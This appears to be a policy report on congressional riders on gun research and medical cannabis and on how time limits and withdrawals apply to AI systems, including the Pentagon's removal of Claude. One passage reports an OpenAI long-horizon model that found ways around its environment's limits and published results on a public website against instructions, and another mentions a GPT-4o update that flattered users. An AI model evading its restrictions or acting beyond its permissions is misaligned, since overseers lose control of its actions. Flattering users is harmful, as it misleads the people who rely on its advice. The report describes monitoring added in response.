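Congress can still write conditions into the next funding law. The stopgap law that runs until December 11, 2026, blocks a proposed budget office rule that would expand political review of federal grants, an ordinary use of a rider. Protecting the money itself has been harder. Republican leaders had already rejected a ban on requests to cancel funds in the last quarter of the fiscal year, according to a *Politico* report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration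 Services*. On September 30, two Democratic senators tried to pass a bill that would have voided the new cancellation and barred such requests within 90 days of the money's expiry. The bill needed every senator's consent, and Ron Johnson, the Republican chair of the Budget Committee, blocked it.

Congress could also give agencies longer to spend the money, which would remove the deadline that makes a late request work. Republican leaders refused to do this for the foreign aid money. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and could put either protection into a must-pass bill, so Trump would have to accept it or veto the whole bill. A ban on late requests would still need someone to enforce it, whereas a later expiry date would give an administration less to gain by waiting.

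## Two long-lived riders: gun research and medical cannabis

Half of the riders MacDonald counted lasted two years or less, but Congress has renewed one on gun research every year since 1996 and one on medical cannabis every year since 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded to the gun rider by giving up far more work than its text required. The Justice Department read the cannabis rider so narrowly that it kept prosecuting growers until an appeals court stopped it.

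### The gun rider of 1996

The CDC studies injuries as well as diseases. In 1993 a study it funded linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of being killed there, and the National Rifle Association lobbied against the agency's work. Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, told the House in 1996 that the CDC's recommendations on firearms showed "an emotional antigun agenda". His rider, now called the Dickey Amendment, became part of the spending law for fiscal 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), the rider provided that none of the CDC's money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control."

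That sentence does not forbid research, but the word "promote" creates a difficulty. A study that finds guns dangerous may help people who campaign for gun control, and a hostile member of Congress could call the study promotion even if the researchers never mentioned a law.

Congress also targeted the CDC's funding for gun research. An earlier House bill would have cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. The final law left the total unchanged, but the report that accompanied it directed $2.6 million to the study of traumatic brain injuries. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency has no legal duty to follow such a report unless the law incorporates it. The CDC could therefore have kept studying guns without breaking the law, but it would have defied the committees that decided its next budget.

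### Why the CDC stopped more than it had to

In 2017 CDC officials told GAO that they had understood the rider to ban advocacy, not research. They had limited gun research anyway, because the agency had lost the $2.6 million and had learned that more cuts could follow. In remarks published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, David Hemenway, who directs Harvard's injury research center, said that appropriators would call the CDC in and threaten large amounts of its funding if it did any research on guns.

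Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues put more weight on confusion in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, writing that officials and researchers were unsure what they could study. Each account may be true of different people, but what happened at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most federal medical research, suggests that the money mattered more than the rider's wording. One of the institutes had paid for a study of whether carrying a gun made people more or less likely to be shot in an assault. Congress then extended the rider to the whole health department, including NIH, from fiscal 2012.

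NIH was now under a rider worded almost the same as the CDC's, but Congress had not cut NIH's budget by the amount it spent on gun research. NIH told GAO that it did not consider the rider so limiting and still supported a broad range of research on violence, including firearm safety. But *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three studies explicitly about firearm injury that NIH funded after President Obama told the health agencies in January 2013 to resume such research.

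| Fiscal year | The rider | Money set aside for gun research |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Covers the CDC's injury prevention money | None; $2.6 million directed to brain injuries |
| 2012 | Covers the whole health department | None |
| 2018 | Unchanged, but with a statement that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence | None |
| 2020 | Unchanged | $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH |
| 2026 | Unchanged | $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH |

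The rider's wording was never the main obstacle to gun research. Obama's 2013 memorandum directed the CDC to study the causes of gun violence "consistent with applicable law", so he had plainly concluded that the rider allowed it. Congress provided no money, however, and the CDC did not rebuild its program. Congress did not set aside money for the research until fiscal 2020, when the rider was still in place. The CDC and NIH have since made dozens of awards for gun research.

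### The clarification of 2018

After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, members of both parties looked for something on guns they could agree on. Alex Azar, the health secretary, had testified the day after the shooting that the rider did not impede his department's research. The statement accompanying the spending law for 2018 noted that he had said the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence."

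That sentence did not amend the rider, and members disagreed about what it achieved. Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat, said that it "effectively repeals" the Dickey Amendment, according to PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center when Congress passed the rider, disagreed. PolitiFact also found that Republican appropriators once described the rider in a committee report in terms that went beyond its text, then returned to the original wording two years later. Officials who feared for their budget had to pay attention to such reports, whatever their legal force.

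The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency unsure whether a particular study would "promote" gun control may also ask GAO for a decision in advance. A favorable decision would have protected CDC officials against a charge of misspending, but it could not have protected the agency's budget the next year.

### What happened to the research

The rider did not ban all federal gun research. The CDC kept counting gun deaths, and in 2018 a gun industry trade association listed CDC studies of guns and suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges, and violence in Wilmington, Delaware (TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* quotes the list). The rider did not cover the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, which kept funding studies of gun crime, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for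 firearm injury prevention research*.

The most quoted estimate of the loss comes from a 2017 article by David Stark and Nigam Shah in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They predicted how much federal money and how many publications each leading cause of death would attract, given how many people it killed. For 2004 to 2014, HowStuffWorks' *Dickey Amendment Blocks Research on Gun Violence, Critics Say* reports the following figures for guns:

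| | Predicted | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | Nearly $1.4 billion | $22.1 million | 1.6% |
| Published studies | Nearly 39,000 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

The large gap shows how neglected the subject was, but not how much of that neglect the rider caused. All eleven years fall after 1996, and the CDC was spending only $2.6 million a year on gun research before the rider. At that rate, it would have spent about $29 million over eleven years, roughly 2 percent of the predicted sum.

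Publication counts give a better idea of the rider's effect. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications declined for about a decade, starting in the late 1990s or early 2000s, between two periods of growth. The economist John Lott, a prominent opponent of gun control, disputed that research had declined in testimony to a House subcommittee. Lott (2019) argued that federal funding had fallen but research had held steady or grown, and pointed to money from foundations and from states such as California.

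The two sides agree that federal money fell. The timing of the decline in publications is consistent with the rider having caused it, but gun homicides also fell steeply in the 1990s, which probably made the subject less urgent. Publications declined in social science as well as in clinical and life sciences, so the loss of CDC money is unlikely to explain all of the decline. Much of the new money that Lott listed arrived only from 2016 onward, two decades after the rider, so it could not have replaced what the CDC stopped doing in between.

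Dickey changed his mind. "I have regrets," he said of the years without research, in a remark quoted by the Consortium for Risk-Based Firearm Policy, a group of researchers and advocates. Congress kept renewing the rider anyway.

### The fight over money since 2020

On March 7, 2019, two months after Democrats took control of the House, the subcommittee that writes the health department's budget held a hearing on gun research. It was the subcommittee's first on the subject since 1996, according to Rasouli's *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years*. The House then passed a bill with $50 million for the research, split between the CDC and NIH, and Congress settled on $25 million.

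Each agency still had $12.5 million in fiscal 2026, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The CDC's share is nearly five times what it spent in 1996, or a little more than twice as much after inflation. The amount has not changed since 2020, so inflation has cut its value by about a fifth.

Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee have tried to end the funding three years in a row. The American Public Health Association's press release *House Appropriations Bill Would Eliminate Funding for Crucial Firearm Injury* reports that the committee approved such a bill for fiscal 2025 by 31 votes to 25. *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), from the gun control group Giffords, describes the same proposal for 2026, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats list the CDC's share among the cuts proposed for 2027. Congress kept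 the funding after the first two attempts. It had not settled the third when it passed the stopgap law that runs until December 11, 2026.

The rider's meaning is also still disputed. The CDC now reads it as banning political action and other activities meant to affect specific gun legislation. Gun Owners of America's *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research* quotes that interpretation and argues that Congress should end the research program or restrict it further. In an April 2025 letter, Harshbarger (2025), a Republican House member from Tennessee, accused the Biden administration of spending research money on promoting gun control "in total violation" of the rider. If the CDC fears another cut, such letters give it a reason to choose its studies cautiously, even if no court would agree with the accusations.

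### The cannabis rider and the Justice Department

Growing, selling or possessing cannabis is a federal crime, even where a state permits it for medical use. Starting in 2001, some House members tried to stop the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with those state laws. The House rejected their proposals six times before adopting one in May 2014, which became law that December.

The rider named 32 states and the District of Columbia and barred the department from using its funds "to prevent such States from implementing their own State laws" on medical cannabis. The department took this to mean that it could not act against the states, for example by suing them, but could still prosecute people whom state law allowed to grow and sell the drug.

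Under that interpretation the rider would have changed very little, since federal law interfered with the state programs mainly through prosecutions of individuals. Some defendants asked judges to stop their prosecutions. One group was accused of running four cannabis stores in the Los Angeles area and nine indoor growing sites. In another case, agents said they had found more than 30,000 plants on 60 acres near Fresno. The trial judges refused these requests, and the defendants appealed before trial.

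### United States v. McIntosh

In August 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided ten of these appeals and petitions together in *United States v. McIntosh*. The court first had to explain why it could hear them, because defendants in federal criminal cases can rarely appeal before conviction or obtain an order halting a prosecution. It reasoned that Congress had forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on a particular activity, and the defendants could ask a court to enforce that restriction.

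They also had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to bring the question to court, because they faced prison. The department conceded this. The Constitution bars taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and the court held that people the government prosecutes with forbidden money may invoke that clause.

The judges then used dictionaries to decide what it means to prevent a state from "implementing" its law, and took "implement" to mean giving a law practical effect. The practical effect of a state law permitting medical cannabis is that people who follow it are not prosecuted. If the federal government prosecutes them, the state's permission has little effect, even though nobody has sued the state. The court unanimously rejected the department's interpretation.

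The court also rejected a broader reading from some defendants, who argued that the rider protected everyone with a state license, including those who had broken the state's rules. The rider protects laws that "authorize" medical cannabis, and the court reasoned that a state does not authorize conduct that breaks its own conditions. Defendants were entitled to a hearing to try to show that they had strictly complied with state law.

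Both sides had quoted members of Congress to support their interpretations, but the court refused to consider those statements. It relied on an opinion that Antonin Scalia wrote as an appeals judge, which held that only the text of an appropriation binds an agency, not what legislators expected. The same principle would have helped the CDC. A judge applying it to the Dickey Amendment would have ignored the committee reports and asked only whether a study advocated or promoted gun control.

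The court also warned that the rider takes away money but does not make cannabis legal, and that the government has five years to prosecute a federal drug offense. "Congress could restore funding tomorrow," the judges wrote, and the department could then charge people for what they had done while the rider was in force.

### What the ruling changed

Strict compliance is a demanding test, but some defendants have passed it. In a Washington State case that the Ninth Circuit (2018) reviewed, the trial judge had let the prosecution continue because records pointed to sales outside the group of patients the growers were allowed to produce for. In another case, Andrew Pisarski and Sonny Moore had pleaded guilty and were awaiting sentence when Congress enacted the rider. A judge found that they had strictly complied with California law and ordered the government to stop spending money on the case.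 The government appealed and lost, according to Justia's *United States v. Pisarski* (2020).

Other appeals courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. In 2022 the First Circuit, which covers Maine, held in *United States v. Bilodeau* that the rider could protect some people who had not followed every state rule, although it found that the defendants' violations were far too serious to qualify. The rider binds only the Justice Department, so for years the IRS continued to deny cannabis businesses many of the deductions that other firms can claim.

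### Who decided what each limit meant

Congress wrote each rider as a single sentence that left room for argument. The Justice Department kept to its interpretation of the cannabis rider for 20 months. In October 2015 Charles Breyer, a federal trial judge in California, rejected that interpretation and limited an injunction against one dispensary accordingly, but his ruling did not bind other courts. The department could keep applying its interpretation elsewhere until people it was prosecuting persuaded the appeals court to reject it too.

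Nobody affected by the CDC's rider was in a comparable position. A defendant whose prosecution violates a rider has a lawyer and good reason to object, but researchers who might have done the studies that an overcautious agency doesn't fund have no right to a grant. The Supreme Court had also made a lawsuit harder in 1993, when it held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum among the purposes the law allows. The CDC's caution could therefore last for more than 20 years without a judge considering whether the rider required it.

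The gun rider's supporters thus got more than Congress had enacted. The appropriators did not need to write a research ban into the law, where opponents could have contested it, because the agency could see what had happened to the $2.6 million. A few committee members therefore had considerable influence over what the rider meant in practice. The committees' views mattered less for the cannabis rider, because the department was willing to test the limit and the courts looked only at the wording.

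### Whether yearly renewal was a real decision

Congress has come closer to deciding on the cannabis rider each year. Members update its list of protected places as states change their laws, and the list has grown from 33 to 53 in the Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027. President Trump proposed dropping the rider in his budget for fiscal 2021, but Congress kept it. According to RTTNews' *President Donald Trump Urges Congress To Protect State Medical Marijuana Programs* (2026), Trump now wants to keep it, although his request omits Nebraska, which has a medical cannabis law. Advocates noticed that the rider was missing from an early House draft for fiscal 2026, according to MJBizDaily's *Congress budget bills address medical marijuana, rescheduling, Chinese grows*, but it was back by the time the bill reached the full committee.

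Committees make most of these choices. The House passed the final bill for fiscal 2026 in January as part of a three-bill package, by 397 votes to 28, and the margin is weak evidence of what members thought of medical cannabis. The open argument that month was about a different provision, a ban on moving cannabis to a less restricted legal category. Negotiators had removed the ban, and two Republican senators tried to put it back (Newsmax's *GOP Senators Move to Block Trump Marijuana Reclassification* (2026)). In April the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis to that category.

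The next renewal could narrow the rider. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would let the department enforce federal law against drug distribution near schools and colleges, but the Senate committee's bill of November 12 would not, according to Martinelli in *New U.S. Senate Spending Bill Retains Medical Marijuana Protections for 48 States*. Until Congress chooses between them, the protection continues under the stopgap law.

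Congress has also kept the rider's central wording since *McIntosh*, although the court invited it to write something clearer. This is reasonable evidence that Congress accepted the court's interpretation, because the ruling was public and cannabis businesses followed it closely. By contrast, many members who renewed the Patriot Act did not know about the phone records program.

There are fewer signs that Congress deliberately chose to keep the gun rider. The responsible subcommittee renewed it for more than two decades without holding a hearing on the research it affected. The rider began under divided government, and according to MacDonald's findings it should have been most at risk when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, in 2009–2010 and 2021–2022, but it survived both periods. The 2019 House bill that would have provided the $50 million also kept the rider.

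By then, supporters of research had little reason to spend effort on removing the rider. The health secretary had said that it allowed research, so repeal would have gained them little legally and given opponents a reason to resist the funding. Stopgap laws make it even easier to leave riders in place. The one Congress passed in November 2025 carried over the previous year's riders without naming them.

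Congress can also make a rider permanent. It did so with some of the restrictions it has placed on federal gun records since 2003, known as the Tiahrt Amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Dickey Amendment has lasted longer, even though Congress must vote on it again every year. Its opponents would gain little if it lapsed, so the yearly contest on gun research is over the $25 million. If the cannabis rider lapsed, licensed growers could be prosecuted for up to five years of past sales, so members from almost every state have a reason to check that it is in the bill.

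## Time limits and withdrawals already applied to AI systems

Congress wrote the gun and cannabis riders, but executive officials and AI companies have set most of the limits on AI systems so far. Some are routine, such as security approvals that expire. Others were sudden withdrawals of systems that people relied on, and these provide the best evidence of what is lost when an AI tool is taken away.

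### The three-year security approval

Before a US agency runs an information system, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the system's security risks. The authorization has usually lasted three years, after which the agency reassesses the system. On paper this is a strict sunset clause, because the agency loses permission to run the system if nobody renews the authorization. But the agency that depends on the system also prepares and signs the renewal, and Congress has no vote.

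Officials came to see these renewals as paperwork. *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2013 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), urged agencies to monitor systems continuously rather than enforce "a static, point-in-time reauthorization". OMB ended the three-year requirement when it revised its main circular on managing information. *Other IT Authorities*, a federal handbook, dates the revision to July 2016. Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* quotes OMB's explanation that agencies should stop treating security rules as "compliance exercises".

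The three-year cycle continued after the requirement ended. CMS's *Ongoing Authorization*, a page the federal Medicare agency last reviewed in October 2026, still contrasts its newer program with a three-year assessment that creates "dangerous security blind spots". The inspector general of the Small Business Administration recommended that the agency either adopt ongoing authorization or reauthorize its systems as needed (SBA OIG, 2022).

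Under ongoing authorization, a system keeps its approval until certain events force a new authorization. The General Services Administration's *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program* lists a significant change to the system and a damaging security breach among these events. Unlike with a fixed-term approval, the system keeps running if nobody acts. Security staff should find problems sooner, but the agency has no set date by which it must decide again whether to use the system.

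Reviewing AI tools when they change makes more sense than reviewing them every three years, because companies often replace their models faster than that. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update its Claude models like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new model before the department uses it.

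Neither kind of authorization covers a gradual change in how people use a tool. Staff might start by asking a chatbot to summarize documents and end up following its recommendations, even though the software and its security have not changed. A security approval also does not establish that the advice is good.

### Rules for high-impact AI

OMB addresses the quality of AI tools in a separate memorandum, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, particularly when officials base decisions on its output. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance and leave room for people to intervene. Most of these requirements come from the Biden administration's rules.

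If a high-impact system performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it meets the requirements. If the agency cannot reduce the risk adequately, OMB says it "must cease the use of the AI". This remedy is harsh, but it depends on the agency finding fault with its own tool, and the agency has no deadline for checking.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for the agency, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The agency must track its waivers and report them to OMB. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that the agency must publish each waiver with a justification, as well as a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Members of Congress and outside researchers can read these, so they have more information than they had about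 the NSA's phone records program. But they learn only what the agency chose to classify as high-impact, and Congress does not vote on any of it.

The memorandum also leaves out national security systems, so it did not govern the most important federal withdrawal of an AI model.

### The order to stop using Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In June 2025 Claude received the highest federal security authorization for unclassified cloud services, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and the company refused.

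On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

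Many civilian agencies, including the General Services Administration, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office, cut off access within days, and some agencies did so within hours. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model because of the ban. The refusal did not rest on a new security review, and Claude had received its high-level security authorization eight months earlier.

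The Pentagon took much longer. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's fast-tracked move to other companies' models. About eight months after the designation, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude a week before that statement, including in military operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The war with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth set his deadline, but the BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed it.

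### What replacing Claude cost

Before the ban, an official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure military networks, disagreed, telling Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

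They may have been describing different jobs. Installing another model can be quick, but staff had built prompts, automated tasks and software around Claude, and the replacements needed approval for use on classified networks. Most of the figures and examples come from the California case and from a Reuters report two weeks after the designation, which Air Force Times carried as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

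| Cost | Basis | Documented or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon finished about two months late | Its own deadline and its later statement | Documented |
| An Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract | Anthropic's evidence in court, which the government did not dispute | Documented |
| Recertifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months | Estimate by the head of a contracting firm | Claimed |
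| Staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel | One unnamed official | Claimed |
| Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's main intelligence platform | One unnamed source | Claimed |
| Anthropic would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full ban stood | Anthropic's forecast | Claimed |

None of these accounts gives the government's cost in dollars. The Pentagon moved everything in less time than the contractor had estimated for one system, so the estimate was probably too high for much of the work. But the department may also have accepted weaker tools or shortened its checks, and its statement that it had stopped using Claude does not address either.

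Some of the delay occurred because people expected officials to cancel the deadline. One agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would go slowly, betting on a deal within six months. Others wanted to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. A deal seemed plausible. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

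Michael admitted that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in his department and said he wanted several AI companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy" (Fortune (2026)). An agency that can switch to a second supplier loses less if it drops the first. A milder fallback strengthened the legislature in the same way in the worked example.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his actions in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban on March 26 and ruled against it on August 27, six months after Trump's order. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found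 that the four-page memo giving the official justification was dated after the public announcements.

The court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the designation under the other law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On September 25 it upheld that designation by 2 to 1. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

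The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the other law (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)), but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin, the California judge, relied on Hegseth's and Trump's attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. The majority thought the contract dispute explained the exclusion and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy.

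As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. Neither court would have made the Pentagon keep Claude, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported on November 18 in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

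Congress played almost no part in this. Without action by the president, Hegseth or a court, the Pentagon would have lost Claude at the end of the phase-out. Hegseth sent the required letters to congressional committees, but the letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered. Members learned more from the lawsuit. Under questioning in that case, the government retreated from its early claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during a military operation. The company had shown that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

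### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

A company can also withdraw a model that its customers want to keep. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they missed the older model's warmer manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

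OpenAI announced the second removal on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. People protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates demand, because most users had free accounts and could no longer select the model. OpenAI also said it had built some of the qualities people missed into its newer models. If so, the second removal hurt users less than the first because of the six-month reprieve.

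The documented consequence of the first removal of GPT-4o is that OpenAI had to reverse it. Users also said they had lost a companion or a creative partner. These losses were real to them, but nobody has a good way to measure the total. OpenAI decided when GPT-4o would end, what would replace it and what usage figures to publish, while users had no vote and no independent assessment of either model.

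Enthusiasm for a model is also a poor guide to the quality of its advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Officials might defend renewing an AI adviser because it agrees with them, even though its agreeableness is a reason to doubt its advice.

### The model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's other withdrawal concerned a model that only some of its own staff could use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the model, which could work on a problem for hours or days without supervision. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around them. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it followed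 the instructions that came with the task and also published them on a public website.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. Staff turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. They also added a monitoring system that can pause a session. It evaluates the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together have a forbidden result.

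OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. The replays are imperfect evidence because the model may act differently in the same situation. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

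Here the model stayed off by default until its developers fixed the problem, which gave them a strong reason to do so. No date forced a decision. But OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them, judged the results and approved the model's return, and outsiders learned about the pause only when OpenAI chose to describe it. Other people had copied the published results before OpenAI took them down, so some harm was already done. OpenAI acknowledges that its first safeguards interrupted users more than necessary but gives no figure for the work lost during the pause.

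A pause was also less disruptive than the Pentagon's, because few people had access to the model and nobody outside OpenAI had built anything around it.

### AI systems with official roles

Albania has gone further than most governments in giving an AI system a formal position. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, minister for public procurement. He said it would eventually decide who won government contracts and keep the process free of corruption. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have.

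Diella's legal role was more modest than its title. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for its creation and operation, so a person was still accountable. The decree set no end date, so unless someone intervenes, Diella keeps its role for as long as Rama's government wants it. Rama's office controls both the system and most of the information about it. Parliament approved the new government as a whole, without a separate vote on Diella. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Nobody has withdrawn Diella, so there is no evidence of what harm removing it would do, and the promised benefits are only the government's claims.

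The United Arab Emirates has created something closer to an AI adviser. In June 2025 its government announced that a national AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The announcement gave no end date. Ministers can ignore the system's advice, but they would have to make a new decision to remove the system.

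## Whether an expiring mandate could limit an AI adviser

The Albanian and Emirati systems keep their roles until somebody removes them. Under an expiring mandate, officials would lose the adviser unless they got the mandate renewed. Few people have proposed this for AI systems that advise governments. The closest proposals deal with public services, safety approvals and software permissions.

### Who has proposed that AI authority should expire

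The clearest proposal comes from Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns in Britain for privacy and free speech online. He wants Parliament and regulators to be able to require that any public-sector AI system posing a high risk to human rights be re-approved after a set period. A public body that failed to get re-approval would have to stop using the system and pay to dismantle it. He would also limit each system to the tasks its operators had disclosed and require new approval for any other use. He offers these ideas for public debate and for any future AI bill. He does not say how long the period should be or who would do a system's work if it were shut down.

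deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives more detail. An operator would file a claim that its system fails less often than a stated rate, on a stated mix of cases, until a stated date. It would also have to name the fallback that takes over when the claim expires, when monitoring raises an alarm, or when anyone changes the system. He calls this "delegated authority that lapses by its own terms". A court could hold an operator that carried on past the date liable for breaking its own filing, without debating whether it had acted reasonably.

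The EU's AI Act already has a limited version of an expiring mandate. Certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, but the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves and need no such certificate.

Other proposals are more technical. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows from aviation, where a change to a software tool can cancel its approval. It argues that documents governing AI should lapse after named events or a set interval. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would let regulators suspend a system's certificate after an incident or a major change, but the system would keep running if they did nothing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a time limit on every permission an AI agent holds. An agent that needs a permission for longer must have it renewed repeatedly, and each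 renewal leaves a record.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, comes closest to comparing AI with expert agencies. He treats advanced AI systems as bodies that know more than their overseers and may have different aims. He borrows narrow grants of power, requirements to give reasons and public comment from administrative law, but not expiry dates or spending limits.

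### The argument in five premises

A legislature that cannot judge an adviser's work can still refuse to renew its mandate. The officials and companies that want to keep the adviser then have to accept the legislature's limits. This argument needs five things to be true:

1. The government could tolerate doing without the adviser.
2. Reviewers can learn about it from other sources.
3. The adviser does not shape its own renewal.
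4. Expiry ends its influence, including in other offices.
5. The term suits systems that companies replace within months.

### Whether the government could do without it

Suppose a benefits office pays 100,000 people and rechecks some of their cases each year. Rechecks catch mistakes, but they burden claimants and sometimes wrongly stop payments. The legislature wants the office to recheck 40 percent of cases. The office's managers and the company that supplies its AI adviser want 80 percent. The office has 40 experienced reviewers who can each recheck 500 cases a year by hand, so without the adviser it could recheck only 20 percent.

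The adviser's backers write the renewal bill. As in the opening example, the legislature will accept anything up to 60 percent, because 60 and 20 are equally far from 40. But the adviser now does most of the work, so the office stops replacing reviewers who leave.

| Reviewers left | Cases the office could recheck by hand | Most the legislature would accept in a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 60% |
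| 30 | 15% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 5% | 75% |
| 0 | 0% | 80% |

Once the last reviewer has left, the backers can get the 80 percent they wanted all along, even though nobody has misled the legislature or changed the law. The legislature could still get 40 percent by writing the renewal itself.

The reviewers who stay may also get worse at working alone. If the last 20 had spent years approving the adviser's suggestions and now worked a fifth more slowly, the office could recheck only 8 percent of cases by hand. The legislature would then accept 72 percent.

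There is some evidence of such a loss. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, after losing access. In a study of 52 novice software engineers by Shen and Tamkin, which *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants who asked for AI help did worse after the help ended, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

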